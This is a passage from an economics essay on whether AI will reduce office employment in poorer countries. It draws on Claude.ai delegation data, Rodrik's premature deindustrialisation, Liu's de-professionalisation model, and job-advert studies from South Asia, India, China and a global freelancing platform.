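The size of this gap is uncertain because habits change quickly. The adjusted figures come from August 2025, when automation on Claude.ai was unusually high. By November, the share of conversations in which users handed over a task with minimal back-and-forth had fallen from 39 to 32 percent worldwide, possibly because Anthropic had changed the product. The gap between countries still ran in the same direction in November.

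Anthropic's latest release, dated June 26, 2026, has no new figures for delegation by country but adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Anthropic (2026) asked them what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. The average answer was about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries. Anthropic suggests that AI may substitute for more of workers' everyday tasks in lower-income countries, even though fewer jobs there are exposed to AI.

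This fits the Atlas's higher substitution share in low-income countries, but other explanations are possible. People with at least 15 years of experience gave answers about 10 points lower than people in their first year of work, so experience could explain some of the difference if respondents in poorer countries were younger. The answers are also opinions about what AI could do, and people who delegate more to AI tend to rate it more highly.

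### Why delegation is not the same as losing work

Delegating a task and losing a job can happen together or separately. In two hypothetical cases, an exporter asks Claude to translate a letter and a market trader uses a phone app for bookkeeping. Both keep their work, and without the translation the exporter might not have written to the foreign buyer at all.

| | User hands over the whole task | User works with the model |
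|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses work | An exporter gets a translation and spends the time finding customers | A teacher improves a lesson plan over several rounds |
| Fewer people do the work | A bank needs fewer typists because AI drafts its letters | Three translators revise AI drafts where five used to translate |

Anthropic's categories separate the two columns, but whether AI replaces workers is a question about the two rows. A country could therefore have a high automation share on Claude.ai without losing jobs, and another could lose jobs even though most of its users work closely with the model.

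In November 2025, 46 percent of conversations were for work, 35 percent were personal and 19 percent were for coursework. Coursework made up a larger share of use in poorer countries. A student who asks for a finished essay may learn less as a result. Her request also adds to the automation share, even though no worker would have been paid to write the essay.

The country figures also leave out the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software, which is the most likely route to replacing staff. They cover Claude.ai, where individuals type requests. About three-quarters of the use through the business interface is automation, and it increasingly includes office work such as processing documents and sorting email. If a bank in Nairobi used the interface to handle customers' complaints, the country data would not show it. Poorer countries could have more delegation by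 individuals but less automation by firms, or more of both.

In the June survey, people who delegate a lot to AI were more optimistic than other users about its effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. This may be because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more, and workers can be wrong about what their employers will do next. Respondents in lower-income countries were more worried about job losses than those in higher-income countries.

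### Early users in poorer countries

Claude's users are a small and unusual group, probably more so where few people use it. About 30 percent of the survey's respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of workers in the United States, and only 12 percent were women. The requests that most distinguished India from the world average were almost all about software development. The data therefore describe Indian programmers much better than they describe clerks, and contain almost no information about street vendors.

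Anthropic has suggested that early users in each country may delegate more, which would explain why the automation share is higher where use is still rare. But its March 2026 report finds that people who signed up at least six months earlier are less likely to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work on them with Claude over several rounds. If only length of use mattered, people would delegate less in countries where most users are long-standing.

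The two findings are consistent if the first users in poorer countries are technically skilled but signed up recently. They might delegate more because, as programmers, they know which tasks Claude can finish, or because they have not yet learned other ways to work with it. People on free accounts might also ask for a finished product right away because they can send only a limited number of messages.

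If new users delegate because they lack practice, the automation share in poorer countries should fall as they gain experience. If they delegate because their budgets are tight, the share may stay high until access gets cheaper. Anthropic could test these explanations by following the same users over time in each country. Its published comparison of newer and longer-term users cannot show which is right, because it leaves out everyone who tried Claude and gave up.

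## Office jobs that poorer countries may never create

Suppose a Rwandan bank opens ten branches and, because software processes its loan forms, hires two clerks for each branch instead of five. Nobody is dismissed, but the country has 30 fewer clerks than it would have had. Exposure measures miss this loss because they count only existing jobs. The World Bank's figure of 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation in developing countries is low partly because those countries still have few offices. If office work would otherwise have grown with income, AI could prevent more office jobs from being created than it eliminates.

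A similar question about factories has a longer history, and most of the reasoning about offices borrows from it.

### Factory jobs that peaked early

Today's rich countries moved many workers from farms into factories, and only later from factories into services. Many poorer countries have begun to lose factory jobs while they are still poor. Rodrik (2016), in *Premature deindustrialization*, documents this pattern with data on 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. He estimates

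manufacturing share = income terms + population terms + country effect + period effect.

For a country with the same income and population, manufacturing's share of employment was 11.7 percentage points lower after 2000 than in the 1950s. This estimate allows for the share to rise and then fall as a country grows richer, and it controls for lasting differences between countries, such as geography.

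Factory jobs also peak earlier, at a lower income per person. On the curve for the years before 1990, they peak at 21.5 percent of employment and an income of $11,048, measured in 1990 international dollars. On the curve for later years, they peak at 18.9 percent and an income of $4,273.

The period effects differ greatly between regions. The table compares the years after 2000 with the 1950s, or with the 1960s for Africa.

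| Region | Manufacturing jobs (points of employment) | Manufacturing output (points of GDP, constant prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 (not significant) | +4.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

Rodrik uses the contrast between the two columns to separate possible causes. If factories become more productive and people do not buy proportionally more of their goods, a country needs fewer factory workers, but its factory output should hold up. That fits the rich countries. In Latin America and Africa, output fell too, so he looks to trade. Most developing countries are too small to affect world prices, and in his model of such a country, manufacturing's share of jobs grows only if

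growth in the relative price of manufactures + productivity growth in factories − productivity growth elsewhere

is greater than zero. As prices fell and these countries opened to imports, their factories had to improve faster than prices dropped, and most did not. Rodrik presents this as an account that fits the data, without claiming a full test of the causes.

### Has the trend reversed?

The main challenge comes from *A manufacturing renaissance* (Kruse, Mensah and colleagues, 2021), which uses newer data for 51 economies from 1990 to 2018, including many more poor countries. It also finds widespread deindustrialisation until the early 2000s, but then a reversal. Between 2010 and 2018, manufacturing's share of employment rose from 11.9 to 13.4 percent in developing Asia and by 1.2 points to 8.4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Adjusted for income and population, the African recovery makes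 up for more than half of the fall between 1960 and 2010.

The growth in African factory jobs disappears when Kruse and colleagues restrict their sample to the countries Rodrik used. The new African jobs also seem to be mostly in small, unregistered firms that sell to local customers. The journal version of the study, *A manufacturing (re)naissance*, distinguishes a revival in several middle-income countries from what may be a first industrialisation in Africa. Gaaitzen de Vries, who led the research, told UNU-WIDER, the United Nations institute that co-produced the data, that the African recovery was a sign that poorer countries still have options in manufacturing.

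A share of 8.4 percent is still less than half of Rodrik's later peak, so the recovery doesn't show that Africa will industrialise as Europe did. But anyone who assumed in 2005 that African factory employment would keep shrinking would have been wrong within a decade, which shows that a forecast that jobs will never appear can be premature.

### Why the cause matters for office work

Whether office jobs in poorer countries will peak early, as factory jobs did, depends partly on why factory jobs peaked early, and economists disagree about that. *Industrial Development* (Amodio, Poschke and colleagues, 2026) reviews three newer explanations. In one of them, Sposi and colleagues attribute the early peaks mainly to faster technical progress in manufacturing than in services, an effect that trade amplifies. If they are right, AI could make office jobs peak early too by speeding up technical progress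 in office work.

Huneeus and Rogerson instead attribute the shortage of factory jobs to slow progress in farming. In their model, workers leave farming so late that they are more likely to move into services than into factories. The shortage would then have little to do with factory technology, making it a poor guide to how AI would affect office jobs. Fujiwara and Matsuyama emphasise how long poorer countries take to adopt new technology in each sector. Their explanation suggests that AI's effect on office jobs would depend on how quickly it spreads to banks and ministries compared with farms.

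### A model of premature de-professionalisation

Liu extends the idea to office work with the term "premature de-professionalisation", in which employment in high-skill services peaks earlier, at a lower level and at a lower national income than it otherwise would.

The model has four sectors: agriculture, manufacturing, high-skill services and low-skill services. High-skill services consist of finance, computing and professional work such as law. Health care and education employ many graduates but count as low-skill because they are less digital and harder to trade. Labour is the only input, so a sector's output is its number of workers multiplied by output per worker. Workers can move freely between sectors, and all earn the same wage.

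In the version without trade, Liu sets the elasticity of substitution between sectors, σ, at 0.5. If output per worker in high-skill services rises by 1 percent, the price falls by 1 percent but people buy only about 0.5 percent more, so the sector needs about 0.5 percent fewer workers. Rising incomes work in the other direction. The two effects together give

growth of the employment share = (ε − σ) × g − (1 − σ) × τ,

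where g is the growth of real income, τ is productivity growth in the sector, and ε is the model's income elasticity for the sector. Liu sets ε at 1.6 for high-skill services, so their share of jobs grows only while 1.1 × g is greater than 0.5 × τ.

Without AI, τ is 2 percent a year, and the share keeps growing as long as income grows by more than 0.91 percent a year. If AI raises τ to 3 percent, income must grow by more than 1.36 percent. In the model, income growth slows over time because more and more people work in low-skill services, where productivity rises by only 1 percent a year. Income growth therefore falls below 1.36 percent well before it would fall below 0.91 percent.

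Without AI, the share peaks at 8 percent of jobs in year 60. Solving Liu's equations with the faster productivity growth puts the peak at about 6 percent in year 43.

In these equations, AI's only effect is to raise output per worker, so the share of office jobs can fall even if AI purely assists workers, as it did in the invoicing company with inelastic demand.

### How trade can reverse the result

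Liu also models countries that trade. A large country still sets its own prices, and exports add to demand. In one simulation without AI, a country's output of high-skill services grows 0.5 percent a year faster than its own use of them. The share of jobs in these services reaches 12 percent after 100 years and is still rising. With AI, Liu expects exports to delay the decline in office jobs but not to prevent it.

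A small country can keep a high-skill service sector only if it can produce at world prices. If AI makes accounting cheaper worldwide and the country's own accountants don't become more productive, it will import accounting and lose those jobs. If the same then happens to its factories, it will be left exporting commodities, and everyone who doesn't produce them will work in low-skill services.

Rodrik's condition for factories, applied to bookkeeping, shows how demanding this could be. If the relative price of bookkeeping falls by 5 percent a year and productivity elsewhere in the economy grows by 1 percent, the country's bookkeepers need productivity growth of more than 6 percent a year to keep their share of jobs. But a small country that exceeds that pace gains office jobs because it can sell to the whole world, so using AI can create office work there even while AI reduces it worldwide.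 Liu's advice that developing countries should adopt AI quickly depends on this difference between one small country and the world, and it can't work for all of them at once unless world demand grows a great deal.

### Three scenarios and their assumptions

Liu simulates three possible effects of AI over 100 years in the version without trade.

| Scenario | Productivity growth a year: farms, factories, high-skill services, low-skill services | Real income after 100 years, compared with no AI |
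|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% | – |
| AI helps only high-skill services | 8%, 4%, 3%, 1% | +2.4% |
| AI helps every sector | 8.4%, 4.4%, 3%, 1.4% | +19% |
| AI helps every sector and creates new kinds of products | As above, with stronger demand for high-skill services and easier switching between sectors | +28% |

The 2.4 percent is small even though, by year 100, each worker in high-skill services produces 2.7 times as much as without AI. These services employ few people, and their share of spending falls as they get cheaper. The 28 percent is harder to interpret than the other figures because people in that scenario have different tastes, so their real income isn't strictly comparable with real income in the other scenarios.

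Because the model leaves out capital, all income goes to workers as wages, and the owners of AI systems cannot take a growing share of it, which Liu acknowledges is a serious omission. Countries also don't have to pay for computers and power lines. Everyone in the model earns the same wage, so an accountant who becomes a cook loses no income. The model can therefore show that office jobs become scarcer, but the claim that countries lose *well-paid* jobs comes from separate data on earnings.

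Some of the assumed numbers are also far from what poor countries have experienced. Farm productivity grows by 8 percent a year in the baseline, more than five times its historical rate in poorer countries. The simulated economy becomes 15 times richer in a century, which Liu says took the United States about 250 years. The dates of the peaks are therefore not forecasts for any real country, although Liu tries other growth rates in an appendix.

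The boost from AI that Liu assumes, on the other hand, may be too small. At one extra percentage point a year, office workers would need 14 to 26 years to reach the 15 to 30 percent productivity gains that most workplace experiments have already found. Those gains apply to particular tasks rather than a whole sector, but AI agents can now do much more of an office job than the tools Liu had in mind in 2024.

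The assumptions about demand matter even more. Liu sets the income elasticity at 1.8 for low-skill services and 1.6 for high-skill services, but warns that the high-skill figure is hard to estimate because businesses buy most of those services. Comin and colleagues found the highest income elasticity in finance, insurance and real estate. Their category does not exactly match Liu's high-skill services, since Liu counts real estate as low-skill, but high-skill services could plausibly have the higher elasticity. The table shows the results of Liu's equations with the two values swapped.

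| Income elasticities | AI | Peak share of jobs in high-skill services | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's values | No | 8% | 60 |
| Liu's values | Yes | 6% | 43 |
| Values swapped | No | 19% | 95 |
| Values swapped | Yes | 14% | 62 |

AI lowers the peak by roughly a fifth to a quarter in both cases, so the direction of Liu's result does not depend on this choice, but the number of office jobs does. With the swapped values, a country with AI ends up with more office jobs than Liu's baseline country has without it. AI would raise the peak only if people bought so much more of the cheaper services that the sector needed extra workers, which requires a σ above one.

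### The white-collar bypass

Gmyrek and colleagues, a team from the ILO and the World Bank, describe a related risk they call the "white-collar bypass", in which AI could replace office jobs in poorer countries before they become a common way into stable employment. These jobs make up a large part of the good skilled jobs in poorer countries. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people without elite qualifications stable employment and helped women enter the workforce.

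The white-collar bypass and Liu's de-professionalisation concern partly different jobs. Liu groups workers by industry, while Gmyrek and colleagues group them by occupation. A hospital's filing clerk is therefore in low-skill services for Liu but is central to the white-collar bypass. Both analyses cover programmers. Clerical jobs are probably at more immediate risk, because clerks are among the workers AI is more likely to replace than assist on every major exposure measure, while results for professionals vary.

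For women, the loss could be larger than current employment figures suggest. The Atlas finds only slightly more substitution for women than for men, but it covers only the jobs women have now. In a country where most women farm or sell goods, it misses the girls now at school who might have become clerks by 2040, though it is uncertain whether they would have. In rich countries, clerical work expanded while girls' schooling was also expanding and attitudes to married women's work were changing, so the effect of clerical work itself on women is hard to isolate.

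The jobs available also partly determine how long young people stay in school. Amodio and colleagues describe a study of Mexico between 1986 and 2000, when new export factories hired workers without much schooling. About one student dropped out for every 25 jobs created. Office jobs could instead encourage students to stay, because they usually require a school certificate, so having fewer of them could give students less reason to finish. Liu raises this concern and cites a fall in the share of American school-leavers who go straight to college, from 69 percent in 2018 to 62 percent in 2022. But AI can't explain that fall, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

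Entry-level office jobs also train people for better ones. The AI Frontiers opinion piece *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) compares a country's first export industries with a young person's first job. Workers in these industries learn skills such as quality control, then take them to other employers or start their own firms. If AI does the simplest work, a country may lose this training as well as the wages. The article presents this as a prediction and acknowledges that there is no concrete evidence yet of AI's effect on manufacturing.

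### What would have to be true

The argument for missing office jobs needs four premises:

1. Without AI, office employment in poorer countries would have grown as incomes rose.
2. AI lets organisations do the same office work with fewer people.
3. Demand for office work, at home and abroad, does not grow enough to make up the difference.
4. The people who would have had these jobs do not find others that are as good.

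The differences between income groups support premise 1. According to Liu, high-skill services employ 13 to 20 percent of workers in high-income countries, 6 to 10 percent in upper-middle-income countries and at most 4 percent in poorer ones. But the share does not rise automatically with income. It has recently stalled in Mexico, Türkiye, Bolivia, the Philippines and Viet Nam. AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because Liu published these data less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Even India and the Philippines, well-known exporters of such services, employ no more than 3 percent of their workers in them. Some countries might never have developed a large professional class, even without AI.

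Premise 2 is easier to defend, and it may hold sooner for new offices than for old ones. The Rwandan firm with one clerk kept her because connecting the software to its existing records cost too much. A bank that opens a branch next year has no system to convert and no staff to dismiss, so it can plan the branch around the software. Even where wages are too low to make replacing existing workers worthwhile, new jobs could therefore fail to appear.

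Premise 3 is the hardest to settle. Even if cheaper office services attract many first-time customers in poor countries, AI may serve those customers with little human help, in which case the extra demand would create few jobs. Premise 4 depends on what else the economy offers, and most replies to the argument are about this.

### How to detect a job that never appeared

Layoff records don't include office jobs that were never created, so researchers have to estimate how many there would have been. They could use Rodrik's method and compare countries that reach a given income after the arrival of AI with countries that reached it earlier.

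Suppose clerks made up 5 percent of workers in countries that reached a certain income level in 2000, 4 percent in those that reached it in 2020, and 2.5 percent in those that reach it in 2035. The share drops 1.5 points after 2020, but ordinary software was already lowering it by 1 point every 20 years. At that pace, it would have fallen to 3.25 percent by 2035. Only the other 0.75 points could be due to AI, and changes in trade or government hiring might account for some of that.

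Researchers could look for missing office jobs before 2035. They could compare new bank branches that use AI with new branches that don't, and count the clerks per thousand customers. They could also check whether school-leavers in a given town are less likely to have an office job at 25 than those who left school five years before them, and whether the drop is larger in occupations that AI can do well. If hiring fell for all office jobs, including those AI can't do well, that would suggest a weak economy instead.

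Poor data could easily hide such an effect or make one appear where none exists. Kruse and colleagues found that manufacturing employment in Ethiopia grew by 2.7 percent a year according to the national labour-force surveys, but by 10 to 15 percent according to other official surveys of overlapping periods. A shortfall of less than one point in clerical jobs would not be detectable in statistics that disagree this much. Some of the missing office workers might also be freelancers whom the surveys do not count.

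### Growth led by services

Some economists think services can replace factories as the main source of growth. VoxEU's account of a World Bank workshop gives three pieces of evidence. Productivity gaps between countries' factories have not shrunk in the past three decades, so expanding manufacturing may be a less reliable way to catch up than it once seemed. In India, rising productivity has supported the growth of services, which have provided most new jobs since the 1990s. Service firms in 20 low- and middle-income countries can be highly productive despite being smaller than manufacturers.

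Amodio and colleagues likewise find that business services, computing, finance and logistics now have some of the qualities that made factories valuable. Firms can sell these services abroad and expand quickly, and poorer countries are often furthest behind in them, so they have plenty of room to catch up.

These are also largely the services most exposed to AI. At the workshop, the economist Richard Baldwin argued that developing countries' future gains from trade will come mostly from services that businesses buy, because digital technology makes them easier to sell across borders. But an American firm that can send its bookkeeping to Nairobi over the internet can also give it to an AI model. Kenya's plan to attract a million outsourcing jobs in five years, which the AI Frontiers article describes, depends on Kenyan workers remaining a better choice than AI alone, perhaps because they use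 AI themselves.

Rodrik doubted in 2016 that finance and computing firms could replace factories, because these firms hire mainly skilled people and most workers in poor countries have little schooling. VoxEU reports that he has since called for a different kind of industrial policy, in which governments would work with small and medium-sized service firms and adapt their help to each firm's needs. The policy would aim to raise productivity in the shops, restaurants and repair businesses that already employ most workers, whether or not the country ever has many programmers.

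Liu's model supports this approach. If productivity growth in low-skill services alone rises from 1 to 1.4 percent a year, income after 100 years is about 14 percent higher. That is most of the gain in the 19 percent scenario and about six times the gain from improving high-skill services alone. The gain is this large because low-skill services employ 83 percent of workers by then.

That growth is hard to achieve. Rodrik pointed out in 2016 that most of these services either improve slowly or cannot be exported, so their growth depends on local customers' incomes. Poorer households may also gain little from it. VoxEU cites research finding that higher productivity in Indian consumer services mostly benefited rich households in cities. A more productive shop may also need fewer assistants, for the same reasons that a more productive office may need fewer staff.

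### More expertise with fewer experts

Another reply is that a country can benefit from office work without having many office workers. A tailor who could never afford an accountant might pay an AI service a few cents to do her tax return, which gets the accounting done without creating a job for an accountant. In Liu's model of a small commodity exporter, a lower world price for high-skill services likewise raises the country's real income, because its imports cost less.

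The tailor and her customers benefit from cheaper expertise, but a school-leaver who might have become an accountant's assistant has to look for other work. How much that loss matters depends on whether cheaper expertise also helps businesses like the tailor's grow enough to hire the school-leaver.

The World Bank is much more ambitious, saying in the press release for its 2026 World Development Report that AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It does not explain there how it arrived at that comparison. Liu's 19 percent after 100 years is far less, but Liu estimates average income, while the World Bank's examples are mostly services such as diagnosis, teaching and farming advice, where a country with few trained people could improve quickly.

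The claim also depends on governments first closing gaps in power, internet access, skills and institutions, according to the World Bank. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. A bank in the capital can work around such problems with a generator and a private connection, so it might stop hiring clerks years before a village school can use an AI tutor.

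## What hiring and workplace data show so far

If banks and software companies in poorer countries already need fewer people because of AI, they should be advertising fewer jobs. Job adverts are useful early evidence because an employer can stop advertising long before it dismisses anyone.

National unemployment rates are much less useful. Suppose AI eliminated one in twenty of the jobs in the ILO's automation group, which makes up 4.5 percent of employment in developing countries. Unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, even if nobody who lost a job found other work. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied unemployment in 133 countries from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that national rates cannot be used to detect short-run effects of language models.

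### Job adverts in 84 economies

The broadest comparison of job adverts is *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026) by Jingyun Huang, Yan Liu, He Wang and Shu Yu, a background paper for the World Bank's 2026 report. It covers 84 economies, 42 of them high-income, from 2021 to 2025, using online adverts collected by the company Lightcast. The researchers test whether, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employers advertised fewer of the jobs that AI can most easily take over. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists a control for task exposure in the main calculation.

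This control helps separate substitution from other causes. If a weak economy reduces hiring in all exposed office jobs, adverts should fall both for jobs AI tends to replace and for equally exposed jobs it tends to assist. A larger fall in the first group is therefore better evidence of substitution. Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), three of the same researchers, made this comparison using 285 million American adverts from 2018 to mid-2025. Adverts for the more replaceable jobs fell by 12 percent on average, and by 18 percent in the third year after ChatGPT.

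Across the 84 economies, the World Bank reports a strong effect in high-income countries and a much smaller, statistically insignificant effect elsewhere. Even in the high-income group, the estimated fall is less than 8 percent.

A statistically insignificant result can still be compatible with real job losses. If the estimate for poorer countries were a fall of 1 percent, give or take 3 points, the true effect could be anything from a 4 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The poorer group also combines low-, lower-middle- and upper-middle-income countries, so its average could hide a fall in Indian or Chinese cities and is weak evidence about a low-income country such as Mali.

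The main weakness of studies like this one is their timing. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes American research by Iscenko and Millet, who find that highly exposed jobs are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as information and finance. Adverts for these jobs began falling before ChatGPT's release, around the time the US central bank started raising rates sharply. Comparing equally exposed jobs removes some of this problem, but not all of it if the most replaceable jobs are also the ones employers cut first when money is tight.

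### Low adoption, missing adverts or a different margin

The effect could be weaker outside rich countries because few employers there use AI, because online job adverts miss the jobs it affects, or because AI assists workers more and replaces them less. Researchers cannot tell the first explanation from the last using adverts alone, as an invented example shows.

| | Employers using AI | Cut in replaceable jobs advertised by those employers | Overall fall in those adverts |
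|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Poorer countries, if few employers use AI | 7.5% | 20% | 1.5% |
| Poorer countries, if AI mostly assists workers | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |

The World Bank favours low adoption as the explanation. According to its *From predictions to practice*, AI use is about four times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones, the ratio shown in the table. But employers who advertise online are not typical of their countries. In the World Bank's survey of formal firms, small firms in six developing countries were almost as likely to use chatbots as small American firms. If using a chatbot were enough to reduce hiring, the effect in those countries should be close to the American one. Low adoption therefore explains the result only if the effect on hiring comes from advanced use, such as building AI into a firm's software, where the gap between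 countries is wider.

Poor coverage is more likely to make the estimate less precise than to hide a large effect. The World Bank warns that the data are not fully representative of low- and middle-income countries. Online job adverts there tend to come from larger employers looking for educated staff in cities, and these are the employers most likely to use AI. The adverts leave out market traders and most informal workers, but those people have little exposure to replacement by generative AI. A more serious gap would be clerical jobs in government offices that don't recruit through online adverts.

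The best test for a different margin is to look at employers in poorer countries that use AI a lot. If they cut the same jobs as employers in rich countries, low adoption is the better explanation.

### South Asia

Two World Bank results for South Asia look contradictory. One is a fall of about 20 percent in job adverts, and the other is a fall of 1.6 percent.

The larger figure is for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest to replace. It comes from the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), which covers India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Bhutan and Maldives. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* describes the underlying database of 28 million Lightcast job adverts from 2020 to 2025.

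According to the South Asian Herald, the 20 percent fall is relative to other occupations, so the number of adverts may have fallen by less. For example, if adverts for exposed jobs fell by 10 percent while adverts for other jobs rose by 12.5 percent, the relative fall would be 20 percent (0.9 / 1.125 = 0.8).

The smaller figure, which the World Bank summarises as a 1.6 percent decline in adverts after ChatGPT, comes from 196,202 firms in the region. It is the change associated with a rise in AI exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile, not a fall in all the region's adverts. The two results are compatible because the most replaceable occupations are a small part of hiring. If these occupations made up 8 percent of a firm's adverts, a 20 percent fall in those adverts would reduce the firm's total by 1.6 percent.

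The World Bank splits these firms into three groups: South Asian branches of foreign multinationals, local firms that already had foreign customers before ChatGPT, and local firms that had none. The effect is larger at more globally connected firms, possibly because multinationals can easily move automated tasks to another country, or because purely local firms have been slower to adopt AI. Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* reports that the World Bank's April 2026 update again found slower hiring at multinationals' branches and at suppliers to global firms.

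This pattern points more to low adoption, or a lack of foreign connections, than to a different threshold for replacing workers. Employers that resemble those in rich countries seem to cut the same kinds of jobs, even though their Indian staff earn much less than American staff. The evidence is indirect because the job adverts don't record what each firm uses AI for.

AI has also created some jobs in the region. The share of job adverts related to AI rose from 2.9 percent in January 2023 to 6.5 percent in March 2025, and the South Asian Herald reports that these jobs pay about 30 percent more than other professional roles. They are unlikely to go to the people who would have taken the missing jobs. The World Bank (2026) finds that as the outsourcing industry rapidly adopted AI, its exports surged and experienced workers became more productive, but younger, fairly skilled workers lost jobs.

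### Indian employers before ChatGPT

The most detailed study of a developing country is *AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2024). It covers machine learning, an earlier kind of AI that was mostly used for prediction and classification before generative AI became common. The data come from India's largest jobs website, which hosts about 60 percent of the country's online job adverts. The main sample has 2 million adverts from 25,000 establishments, each defined as one firm in one city.

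Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be misleading, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt it. The researchers therefore proceed in two steps:

1. They predict which establishments will adopt AI from the jobs each one advertised in 2010–12 and from how closely later AI patents match the tasks in those jobs. An advert that asks for AI skills counts as a sign of adoption.
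2. They test whether establishments with a higher predicted chance of adopting AI had slower growth in their other adverts between 2010–12 and 2017–19, compared with similar establishments in the same city and industry.

For an establishment with a 1 percent higher predicted probability of adopting AI, growth in non-AI job adverts was 8.1 percentage points lower over the period. Growth in total adverts was 7.8 points lower, so new AI jobs made up for very little of the loss. Growth in the median wage offer was 4 points lower, mainly because the mix of advertised jobs changed. These effects only make sense for small differences between firms, because multiplying the first by ten would mean growth 81 points lower for a firm with a 10 percent higher probability.

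The fall was largest for corporate managers and was concentrated in skilled, non-routine and analytical work. This counts against the structural-transformation argument, which depends on AI mostly assisting professionals and managers. It also conflicts with the IMF's index, in which these jobs rank as relatively well shielded.

The study's job adverts would not show AI that firms get from consultants or software companies, as Copestake, Pople and Stapleton (2021) point out in *AI, firms and wages*, an earlier version. The sample includes only establishments that advertised in both periods, so it misses jobs at new firms. Adverts also don't show whether anyone was hired. Copestake and colleagues find no district-wide effect by 2020, perhaps because other employers took on the workers or because too few firms had adopted AI to affect a district. The study therefore shows that AI can replace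 skilled staff within Indian firms, but not that it reduced skilled employment in India as a whole.

### India's IT companies

Hiring in Indian IT appears to have almost stopped recently. The country's top IT firms added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of the 2025/26 financial year, compared with thousands the year before, according to Hiru News. Tata Consultancy Services, one of the largest, had cut 12,000 jobs, the biggest reduction in its history.

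The industry is large and its revenue is still growing. Policy Circle reports that Nasscom, the industry's trade association, expected revenue to pass $315 billion in the same financial year, with about six million direct employees. If the argument about missing office jobs is right, we would expect this combination of flat employment and growing revenue.

But these totals cannot show how much of the slowdown AI caused. Foreign clients may have cut their budgets, and companies that hired heavily during the pandemic may have had more staff than they needed. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* tries to separate these causes with data on 13 listed Indian IT firms from 2010 to 2025. It finds a negative effect on hiring in the latest wave of AI but none in the wave around 2016. The recent effect is statistically significant only in the part of the sample with better data. With so few firms,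 one company's reorganisation could change the result.

The lack of an effect in 2016 is compatible with what Copestake and colleagues found for roughly the same years. The 2021 version of their paper left out IT firms because those firms produce AI as well as use it, and selling AI services can create jobs even when the technology saves labour.

### China

China has a large AI industry, so low adoption should matter less there. The World Bank cites a study of online job adverts in China from 2018 to 2024 that found considerable displacement by generative AI. The effects were largest for entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and jobs requiring more education, and in bigger and richer cities. This resembles the pattern in rich countries and is another reason to doubt that AI affects workers differently in middle-income countries.

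Other Chinese research is more positive. Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, count AI jobs in 1.6 million adverts from 2016 to 2024 and match the counts to a national household survey. They find that when employers in a city post 1,000 more AI adverts, local wages rise by about 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The gain is 0.5 to 0.7 percent for women, and men's wages show no measurable change.

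The two studies can both be right because the first measures which jobs disappear, and the second measures whether people in cities with many AI jobs earn more. The household survey also ends in 2022, so the wage gains come almost entirely from the period before ChatGPT. Cities that attract AI companies may have other advantages that raise wages.

A third study, by ShanghaiTech University, used online recruitment data to build a Chinese counterpart to O*NET. Yicai Global's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But Job Disappearance Is False Proposition* reports that the study found pressure on jobs asking for one to three years of experience, but that its researchers expect no general unemployment crisis. People near the start of their careers are therefore the most affected even in the more optimistic Chinese evidence.

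### When the buyer is in another country

A designer in Dhaka might work for a client in Sydney. When deciding whether to replace her with AI, the client compares her fee with the price of an AI subscription in Australia. Bangladeshi wages, power cuts and internet speeds have little effect on that decision.

In *Automation without Borders*, Betai and Chen (2026) study this kind of work on a global freelancing platform. Most clients are in the United States, Australia and Britain, most workers are in developing countries, and 91 percent of transactions cross a border. The researchers track contracts in more than 2,700 skills from January 2022 to December 2024. To measure each skill's exposure to AI, they asked a GPT model 100 times how well AI could do the work with little human help, and averaged the answers. Writing scores 0.91 out of 1 and soldering 0.29.

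They then estimate

log(contracts) = −0.608 × (after ChatGPT) × exposure + skill effect + week effect.

The skill effect removes lasting differences in popularity between skills, and the week effect removes changes that hit the whole platform. With these scores, contracts for writing fell by about 31 percent relative to contracts for soldering. The table gives Betai and Chen's results for workers in developing countries. Each figure compares a skill with average exposure to a hypothetical skill that AI cannot do at all.

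| Outcome | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −34% |
| Total value of contracts | −43% |
| Active workers | −35% |
| Contracts per worker | −37% |
| Average value of a contract, for workers who stayed | +41% |

Betai and Chen also report that total value fell by 53 percent. That figure appears to be the effect in logarithms (0.82 × 0.65 = 0.53), which converts to a fall of about 41 percent, close to the figure in the table.

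Part of this looks like augmentation. Clients who stayed on the platform bought fewer but more valuable jobs, and workers with low ratings before ChatGPT improved the quality of their work. But workers who stayed had 37 percent fewer contracts, worth 41 percent more on average, so their earnings were about 11 percent lower (0.63 × 1.41 = 0.89), a difference that isn't statistically significant. Across the whole market, total value fell by more than the number of contracts, so the average contract became cheaper. The 41 percent rise therefore applies only to workers who kept winning contracts. The share of jobs and earnings going to the top 1 percent of workers rose by 17 to 20 percentage points.

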